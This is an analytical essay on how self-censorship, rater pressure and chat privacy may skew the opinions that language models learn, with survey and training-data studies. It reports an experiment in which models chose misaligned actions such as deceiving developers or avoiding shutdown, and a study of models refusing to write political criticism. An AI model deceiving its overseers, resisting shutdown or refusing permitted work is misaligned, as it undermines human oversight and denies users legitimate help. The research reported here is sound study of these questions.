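On the town's forum, silence made a majority look larger than it was, but it can also make a majority look like a minority. Suppose 600 people hold view A and 400 hold view B. If 20% of the first group and 50% of the second post once each, there are 120 posts for A and 200 for B. View A then accounts for only 37.5% of the posts, although 60% of the people hold it.

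The rule is simplest in odds:

odds of A in the posts = odds of A in the population × (A's posting rate / B's posting rate)

In the example this is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, or three posts for A to every five for B. The number of posts per person matters in the same way. If everyone who posts for B posts twice, the odds halve to 0.3 and A's share of posts falls to 23%.

Anyone who knew the ratio of the two sides' posting rates could divide by it to recover the true 60%, but the ratio can't be worked out from the posts alone. The posts would look the same if only 37.5% of people held view A and both sides posted equally often. Collecting ten times as many posts would therefore give a more precise estimate of the 37.5% without correcting it.

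### Who writes the public record

A small share of users writes most public posts. In the summer of 2021, the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by American adults, according to the Pew Research Center analysis summarised in infoDOCKET's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021). *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found a similar pattern in news comments. A few commenters dominated discussions of politics more than discussions of any other subject, and the most widely read articles had the most concentrated discussions.

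Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found that the few people who post most about politics hold different opinions from everyone else, so the balance of posts doesn't match the balance of public opinion. He used two large election surveys that asked Americans how often they posted about politics and how warmly they felt towards each party. The people whose warmth towards the two parties differed most posted the most, and overall political posting fell between the surveys.

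Törnberg weighted users of Twitter, now X, by how much they posted and estimated that Democrats led Republicans by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead on this measure, although the site still had slightly more Democratic users. Many Democrats kept visiting but posted far less. The surveys don't show why, and these users may have lost interest or disliked the site's new direction rather than been afraid to post. Any of these reasons would change the text, so a skewed record is not in itself evidence of self-censorship.

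People in Britain also seem to be posting less. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The share of adults who worry that their posts will cause them problems later rose from 43% to 49% in a year. Some people Ofcom interviewed now prefer posts that soon disappear, which a developer gathering text months later would not find.

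In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) compared the political leanings of members and posts in r/politics, a Reddit community where people share news articles. About 58.6% of active members were liberal, but 74.4% of the links led to liberal-leaning content. If people link to sources that share their politics, these figures imply that liberals posted about twice as many links each as everyone else.

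To see whether silence could produce such gaps, Zhao and colleagues asked 58 members of 12 political communities how likely they were to share particular opinions. Participants were likely to share an opinion in 47.2% of cases when they thought most of the community agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they thought it didn't. If members of r/politics, 58.6% of whom are liberal, posted at those rates, liberals would account for about 71% of posts, which is close to the real figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the participants were imagining what they would do, and liberals may like posting links more.

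### From text to model

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three families of models whose developers had published the training text. They used other language models to classify samples of the documents, and found that most of the pretraining documents leaned neither left nor right, but that there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

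The researchers then had each model respond many times to 239 policy statements from European voting guides, using many different wordings. They compared the model's positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in its training text. The correlation was 0.88. It was already present in most of the base models and persisted after later training.

This result is expected if models absorb opinions from text. But the opinions in the three collections of pretraining text were very similar on the eight issues, so the study could not show that a model trained on different opinions would have given different answers.

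*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) bears more directly on hidden preferences because it compares models with both text and surveys. On 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion and voting rights, the models' leanings strongly reflected those of their training text but did not correlate strongly with survey respondents' opinions. So a model may follow the text where it differs from survey answers. Self-censorship could explain the difference, but so could the fact that lawyers, journalists and campaigners write much of the public text about court cases.

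Only an experiment can show that text causes a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran one on a different subject, the behaviour of AI systems. They compared four small models that differed in how much text about AI they were pretrained on. For two of them, invented documents about AI made up roughly 1% of that training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

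| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same later training, which weakened the effects but did not remove them. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Later training can therefore reverse a skew as well as preserve it.

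In this experiment, the nearest equivalents of silence and misstatement are removing text and adding invented text, but neither is very close. The filter removed almost everything about AI, about 9% of all documents, while self-censorship thins out one side of a debate. Tice and colleagues also generated thousands of documents for each question they covered, far more than a few worried teachers would write about a mine. Their results show that pretraining text can shape a model's dispositions, at least in small models making simple choices, but not that self-censorship has done so.

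A closer test, which none of these studies ran, would start with a group whose private opinions researchers had measured, and train one model on what its members wrote in public and another on what they wrote in confidence.

### Governments and training text

Researchers know more about what governments do to the written record, because they can trace text from state media. For an early study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained simple language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions of the software associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives.

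For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of Chinese web text for long passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3 million documents matched, about 1.64% of the collection. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copies in place.

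The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model, extra pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time. In a comparison of 37 countries, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

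In the Llama experiment, extra training on ordinary Chinese web pages, with the matching state text removed, also made the model more favourable to the government, though less so than training on the scripted news. Self-censorship could have caused this, if fearful writers left out criticism, but so could sincere support for the government or state text that the search had missed.

Such material also comes from countries other than China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and found that state media makes up a large share of web text in several languages that have little other text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

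For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It made the requests from an internet address in Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict political criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about more permissive places, such as Japan and Britain. The Associated Press covered the study in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

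The Board could not determine the cause. The models may have learned reluctance from their training text, or their developers may have trained them to be careful about requests that could get someone arrested. When the models advised against protesting, their explanations often mentioned danger to the user and rarely praised the government, which fits the second possibility. But the Board cautions that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

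State censorship is an imperfect stand-in for self-censorship. A state can add text as well as remove it, and the added text repeats the same phrases many times. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of consistently worded material in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. Self-censorship in English meets almost none of these conditions. Someone who says nothing adds no text, and people who soften their views do so in their own words, among an enormous amount of other writing. Studies of state media may therefore overstate the effect of self-censorship on a model.

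Self-censorship, on the other hand, can affect subjects that no government cares about, and there is no list of websites to block. Even where the source of pressure is known, filtering is only a partial remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a developer filtered Russian-language text on some topics because the law had suppressed alternatives to the state's view. This makes the official view less dominant, but, like removing fake accounts from the town's forum, it does not restore what people were afraid to write.

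The two kinds of censorship are also hard to separate in practice, since people censor themselves partly because the state punishes others. Yang and Roberts list repression, censorship and self-censorship together as influences on training data. A study of Chinese text measures their combined effect, without data on what the people who wrote the text privately thought.

### Models compared with surveys

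If models learn the distortion in public text, their answers to opinion questions should differ from those in representative surveys. They do differ, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers ask the questions.

One method is to have a model answer many times as a member of the public and count the answers. Another is to ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. Researchers often measure the error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's. In the example at the start of this section, the posts differ from the population by 0.225 on this measure.

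In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with three base models and their post-trained versions, using 59 economics questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans.

| Model | Error when answering as members of the public: base → later-trained | Error when estimating percentages: base → later-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
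| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.19 |

The base models were hardly more accurate on this measure than giving every option an equal share, which would produce an error of 0.27, although they did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, had the smallest error, 0.14, when it estimated percentages. The later-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

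Later training seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers more than its knowledge of what people think. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick options at random in fixed proportions, such as 70% and 30%. In one model family, the error was 0.24 for the base model and grew at each of three stages of later training, to 0.44. They also had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people of a given age, race, income and party. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 trials. Asking the model for percentages instead cut the error against Pew's data from 0.46 to 0.22.

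A model can even give a different answer from the one it estimates to be most common. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. When the models answered for a particular group, the two answers differed on 37% of questions.

This narrowing could make a modest skew in the text much worse. A model that reproduced the posts in the opening example would express view B 62.5% of the time. If later training makes it almost always give its most probable answer, it will almost always express view B, even though most people don't hold it. Later training can also teach a model to decline to take sides, or add new distortions if the raters withhold their real views.

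A model's estimates can match a survey well even if the model has learned little about the population. In Liu and colleagues' test, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's percentages among all the countries and regions, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's estimates.

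A mismatch also does not prove that anyone hid a view. People who write online differ from the public in many ways, and surveys have errors too. For example, Grief-Albert and colleagues left out people who refused to answer, some of whom may have been the most cautious. A more telling test would check whether models' errors are larger on subjects that people are known to misreport more, and whether those errors lean towards the socially safer answer, but these comparisons did not check either.

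### Private, anonymous and historical writing

One could reply that hidden views still appear in training text, because people express them in diaries and letters, under false names, or years later when the danger has passed. A model trained on all this might be able to predict what the teacher thinks even if she never posts under her own name.

This is a good argument that models learn that hidden views exist, but a weaker argument that they learn how common those views are. Most private messages never reach the public web. Anonymous writing does, but it can be self-censored too. Reddit users mostly write under pseudonyms, yet Zhao and colleagues' participants were still much less willing to share an opinion they thought unpopular. Anonymous communities can also distort the record in the opposite direction. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a study of web text used for training, notes that anonymity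 and community norms can amplify abusive language that is rare elsewhere. Angry forums are therefore a poor sample of the views polite people keep to themselves, and developers who filter out abuse may remove some sincere opinions with it.

Memoirs and archives can reveal what people hid, but they appear too late to show what people are hiding now. A model may also mix periods. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, and could not tell whether the models' answers reflected one period or a mix.

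Published surveys are probably a better source. They may help explain why models estimate percentages more accurately than they imitate individuals, though none of these studies traced the estimates back to the polls. A model that has learned the results of a confidential survey can report them even if the town's forum is badly skewed. But it can do so only for questions that pollsters have asked, and only if the user asks what people think rather than for the model's own view.

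### When people learn public opinion from a model

The distortion could reinforce itself. Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot what people in mining towns think of their mines. The chatbot has learned from forums where opponents keep quiet, so it tells her that nearly everyone supports the mines. She concludes she is more alone than she thought and deletes her post, so the next model learns from a forum with even fewer posts from opponents.

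Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose 60% of people hold view A, but everyone believes it is the minority view. If 27.9% of its holders post, compared with 47.2% of the other side, view A supplies 47% of the posts. It still looks like the minority view, and a model trained on the posts would confirm the mistake. At these rates, any majority smaller than about 63% could stay hidden this way. A larger majority would write most of the posts, which would correct the false belief.

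The evidence supports parts of this loop. Zhao and colleagues found that people who think they are outnumbered are less willing to speak, and the research on training text suggests that models pick up opinions from it. People also consult chatbots about politics. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used one to inform their choice. But looking up a party's policies is different from asking what other people think, and none of these studies tested whether a model's answer changes what people believe others think, whether they then post less, or whether the effect reaches a later model's training text.

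The loop may also be weak, since pooled research on the spiral of silence found that perceived support mattered little to whether people spoke up. The teacher probably knows more about the parents at her school than a chatbot does.

The effect could also run in reverse. If the chatbot drew on a confidential survey and told the teacher that 40% of the town wants the mine closed, she might feel safer speaking up. Researchers could test both directions by randomly giving people a model's estimate of local opinion, a survey's estimate or neither, and then recording what they post.

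## Do people hold back when they rate or talk to AI?

Besides public text, language models learn from what people tell developers directly. Paid raters compare answers, and ordinary users chat with finished systems and sometimes vote on the replies. Neither group is speaking in front of neighbours or family, so both might be more candid than someone posting on a town forum. But raters are accountable to whoever pays them, and people whom users never expected can end up reading their chats.

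### What a paid rater has to lose

Suppose the teacher from the mining town takes evening work rating AI answers, and she has to compare two answers about whether a mine should close. Nobody in town will see her choice, but the platform stores it under her account, where the client and anyone who checks her work may be able to see it.

Raters have good reason to care what these people think. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. Task instructions quoted in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) include the warning that "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Academic researchers set similar terms for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models. Paid participants had to justify their evaluations and were told that submissions without enough detail or care "cannot be accepted".

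Some employers also watch their workers closely. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan who worked for a contractor that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. The worker described a biometric check-in and software that recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. This doesn't show that anyone objected to a worker's opinions, but she would find it hard to believe that her answers were anonymous.

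It is less clear what the client wants to hear. Data workers often don't know whom they are working for, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid. That is preference falsification, but the review covers many kinds of labelling and doesn't estimate how often it happens.

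Agreement scores can give a rater a clearer target. Suppose a platform drops anyone who matches the majority less than 75% of the time. In 70% of the teacher's comparisons, one answer is plainly better, and she matches the majority on 90% of those. The rest concern disputed subjects such as mines, where her sincere choices match the majority's only 30% of the time. Her score is 72%, so she loses the work. If she guessed the majority's choice on the disputed subjects and was right 80% of the time, she would score 87% and keep the work. The threshold skews the data even if she stays honest, because the platform then stops collecting her ratings.

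Developers have differed on whether to select raters who agree with each other. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI picked raters for GPT-3 who often agreed with each other (about 76% of the time). Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they "did not filter workers based on agreement", as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes. Current practice is harder to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of models and found few details about how developers select and train raters.

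Written guidelines can keep a rater's own opinion out of the scores entirely. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes taking 20 AI training contracts on five platforms in eight months. On one project, she writes, the managers wanted raters to justify their scores by copying from the scoring guidelines.

A rater who follows such rules is not falsifying her preferences, just as a judge is not when she applies a law she dislikes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, as its subtitle indicates, distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement from those who supply evidence and those who have authority to decide. A developer who wants the first kind has not asked for the teacher's own view of the mine, so it would be a mistake to treat her ratings later as a record of human values.

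### How far people go to please a researcher

Economists and psychologists have measured a milder pressure, the wish to give researchers the result they want. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) reports seven online experiments in which about 19,000 people played standard economic games or did simple tasks. The researchers told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher amount than they normally would, and told others the same about choosing a lower amount. The two groups' averages differed by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. When the researchers only said what they expected people to do, the difference was about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations.

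A newer study, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, a platform that also supplies raters for AI research. Some learned the study's hypothesis and others did not. Those who learned it understood what the researchers expected but did not change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited.

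Politeness alone therefore probably distorts ratings only a little. But these experiments tested the wish to please, and a rater may also fear losing her income.

### What the ratings show

If raters feel pressure to be agreeable, they might favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pattern in three preference datasets. They had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, and score each answer from 0 (strongly challenging the claim) to 6 (explicitly validating it). They then counted how often people preferred the more validating answer.

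| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

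Much of this pull occurred where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a good answer would push back, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models.

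The study can't show whether anyone hid a preference, since people may sincerely like answers that agree with them. Chatbot Arena's voters have no rating job to lose, yet they favoured validating answers about as often as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. This suggests that fear of the client is not the main reason raters favour such answers, although the two groups saw different questions and answers. If raters do misstate their views, they might favour answers that sound cautious or respectable, which a measure of agreement with the user would not detect.

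Community Alignment is the closest thing here to a confidential survey. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its designers told raters to rely "solely on your own opinion" and said they wanted data nobody could trace to an individual. The vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour. These conditions may explain the small gap, but the raters also came from different countries and compared different answers, and nobody has tested the conditions separately.

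### Do raters have settled preferences to hide?

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific" and "accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

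The original choices may still have reflected real preferences. The page showed only one answer, so a participant with a slight preference between two unfamiliar texts could easily have forgotten which she picked. Some may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out only when asked, or they may not have wanted to contradict the researcher who was paying them, which would be self-censorship. Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter for training because both produce the same data. It does matter for choosing a remedy, because anonymity might help a rater who is afraid to object but not one who has no preference.

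In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to identical or similar material. In the PRISM dataset, scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 comparisons. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and 16.7% of their ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

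Careless clicking explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

People seem to rate more consistently when they have a strong preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

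Average ratings can also be stable when individual raters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was about 0.97 out of 1. But this can't rule out falsification, because if all the raters lean towards what they think the client wants, both halves will lean the same way.

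Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress. The reward model learns from an average over the states raters were in:

P(A preferred to B) = average over states *s* of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, s) − r(B, s)))

Suppose relaxed raters split evenly between a soothing answer and a blunt one, while stressed raters choose the soothing one 73% of the time. If half the ratings come from stressed raters, the soothing answer wins about 62% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.47 points higher. More ratings from the same workforce would only make that figure more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They note that public datasets rarely include reliable rater identities or records of working conditions.

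Ordinary checks might not reveal such errors. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more damage if the reversals fell on the closest comparisons. Those are also the comparisons where a rater could most easily give the expected answer without looking careless.

### An experiment that would measure falsification

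No study here directly measures how often people rating AI answers knowingly choose one they think is worse. Four causes could produce the same misleading choice, and each needs its own test.

| Cause | What the rater does | What should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Prefers one answer but picks the other under pressure | Making the choice untraceable |
| Carelessness | Clicks without reading | More time, or a reward for attention |
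| Instability | Has no settled preference | Simply asking again later |
| Obedience | Applies a rule she may disagree with | Different instructions |

Researchers could hire raters through an ordinary platform, give them all the same comparisons, and ask them all to choose the answer they personally prefer. Half would work under normal conditions, with named accounts and an agreement score that affects future work. The other half would have guaranteed pay and a system that could not link choices to accounts. Some comparisons would concern disputed subjects, and others would have one obviously better answer. Everyone would repeat some comparisons a week later.

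Suppose 73% of the traceable raters and 60% of the untraceable ones choose the expected answer on disputed subjects, while 91% and 89% choose correctly on the obvious comparisons. Because the two groups do about equally well on the obvious comparisons, carelessness from guaranteed pay would seem to explain at most a small part of the 13-point gap on disputed subjects. The repeated comparisons would show how much raters change their minds anyway. The result would still depend on whether raters believed the promise of anonymity, so the researchers should ask them.

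Asking raters to explain their background could work against such a promise. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowdworkers judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their identity had shaped each judgement. The workers gave much richer explanations than a demographic form would collect, but the task could leave them feeling emotionally exposed. A developer may need to know that the teacher lives beside a mine to understand her rating, but that detail could also identify her.

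### Candour with chatbots

An ordinary user has no client to satisfy. If she thinks only a machine will read her words, she largely lacks an audience, which is the first of Blair and colleagues' conditions for sensitivity bias.

Some evidence suggests that people open up more when they believe they are talking to a computer. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people do a health interview with an animated character on a screen. Participants who believed a computer controlled the character reported less fear of opening up, and less effort to make a good impression, than those who believed a person did. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose. The interviews were about health and feelings, so the effect on political opinions could be different.

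Today, by contrast, companies often store chatbot conversations, and their staff may review some of them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 users and found that they weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, but often misunderstood how the systems handled their data. Some people may therefore be candid only because they misunderstand who can read what they type.

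It is not known whether a clear warning would change what users type to a chatbot. Stoycheff's experiment with website notices suggests that a visible sign of data collection can have a chilling effect, but Karpa's promise of encryption in Kazakhstan made no detectable difference. Neither study tested chatbots. A company could do so by telling randomly assigned groups of users that it deletes their chats, stores them or lets staff read them, and then comparing which subjects each group raises.

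The audience for a chat can also change after someone has written it. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 US attorneys general had moved to block the sale of its users' chats. In December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that user data would move with the platform, except that of under-18s. People who had confided in a companion could not have known who would later own their conversations. Removing names protects them only partly, given how often AI systems have linked anonymised conversations to their authors.

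If such cases make people more careful, the most sensitive subjects will be the first to disappear from the chats that developers learn from. The teacher might stop asking about the river, or say she is asking for a friend. Even a frank chat is an uncertain record of what she wants. She could ask for the best arguments for the mine because she agrees with them, or because she has to answer them at a meeting.

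### Do written principles remove the problem?

Human ratings may matter less than they used to. Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly rely on AI-generated training data and feedback. Anthropic, for example, uses the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 to generate training examples and rank answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings could become less central, but argue that human preferences still matter in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

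Principles remove the rater's fear of the client, but they give more influence to the people who write them, a much smaller group with employers, customers and regulators of their own to consider. Nobody has shown that the people who wrote Claude's constitution held anything back. If they did, their omissions would affect every judgement based on the text, whereas one timid rater affects only her own comparisons. But anyone can read the constitution and dispute a sentence in it, which is rarely possible with a company's private ratings. Chalkidis found that developers' documents often leave unclear who chose a model's objectives.

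The AI system that applies the principles has to interpret words like "fair" and "harmful", whose meanings it learned largely from public text. If self-censorship has skewed that text, it can also skew how the system applies the principles. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes AI systems that label text in socially acceptable ways instead of accurately. Some rarely label text hateful, some apply that label too freely, and some turn strong political positions into neutral ones.

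Well-meant wording in an AI judge's instructions can add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values made the model agree inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

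AI judges can also change their choices under pressure. Wu pressed 13 models to abandon a choice they had just made, and the median model did so 91% of the time. This suggests that an AI judge's stated preference changes easily, but it doesn't estimate errors in training, because training systems don't normally challenge a judge's choice.

Replacing raters with AI judges also disadvantages people who hide their views. If the teacher could rate answers in true confidence, her opinion of the mine could reach a model without ever appearing in public. That opinion would be missing from the training data of an AI judge trained on the town's forum.

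## Can hidden preferences be inferred from behaviour alone?

Economists and AI researchers have long inferred preferences from choices, but they always start by assuming how preferences lead to behaviour. A developer who cannot question raters in confidence could try to infer their private preferences the same way. If the developer's assumption ignores the possibility that raters hide their preferences, the results can be wrong however many choices the developer collects.

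### Working backwards from choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the inverse method. Researchers fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using this function improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

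Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people with given preferences choose. The simplest is that they always pick the option they value most. A looser one, Boltzmann rationality, is that they pick better options more often, with a probability proportional to e^(value of the option). With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

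Economists often use the same formula but explain the apparent randomness differently. According to Rawat and Rust, a choice looks random in these models because it depends partly on things the researcher can't see. A driver might take a slow road because she has a parcel to collect. The standard formula assumes that such influences don't favour any one option, so they even out over many trips. A rater's fear of the client is also invisible to the developer, but it pushes every frightened rater towards the same answer.

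### A majority that looks like a minority

Read backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a share of choices into a difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q))

Here *q* is the share of raters who choose answer A. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the same expression describes what the assistant learns under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on preference data without a separate reward model.

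Suppose answer A criticises a mine and answer B praises it. Sixty percent of raters privately prefer A, but 30% of that group choose B because they think the client likes mines. Everyone who prefers B chooses B. Observed support for A is therefore 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

Sincere choices would have given a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41. The actual choices give ln(0.42/0.58), or −0.32, so the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. If the starting odds are even and β is 0.2, the textbook solution described earlier would favour B by about 5 to 1. With sincere choices, it would have favoured A by about 7.6 to 1.

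The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. The raters who hide their preference are 18% of the total. If a random 18% of all raters had instead mistakenly chosen the answer they didn't prefer, A would still have won 56% of the comparisons. Wu found that reversing between a sixth and a third of labels at random, depending on the model, halved the average lead that reward models gave the preferred answer, so that answer still scored higher on average.

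The developer can't find the mistake by studying the choices, because many different populations would have produced them:

| Privately prefer A | A's supporters who choose B | B's supporters who choose A | Observed support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 17% | 42% |
| 42% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| 50% | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% | 42% |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

Qu and colleagues give the general formula behind the table. If *p* is true support for A, *h* is the share of A's supporters who choose B, and *f* is the share of B's supporters who choose A, then

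q = (1 − h)p + f(1 − p)

The developer observes *q* and must work out three unknowns from it. As with the forum posts, more data would not help, because every row of the table would still fit. The developer therefore cannot identify true support from the choices.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer sees only her behaviour, *p(R)*, but knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

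Even this observer cannot recover *R*, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and does whatever the person did would work with all of them. A teacher who praises the mine might want it open, might want it closed and be hiding this, or might not care.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest:

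- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

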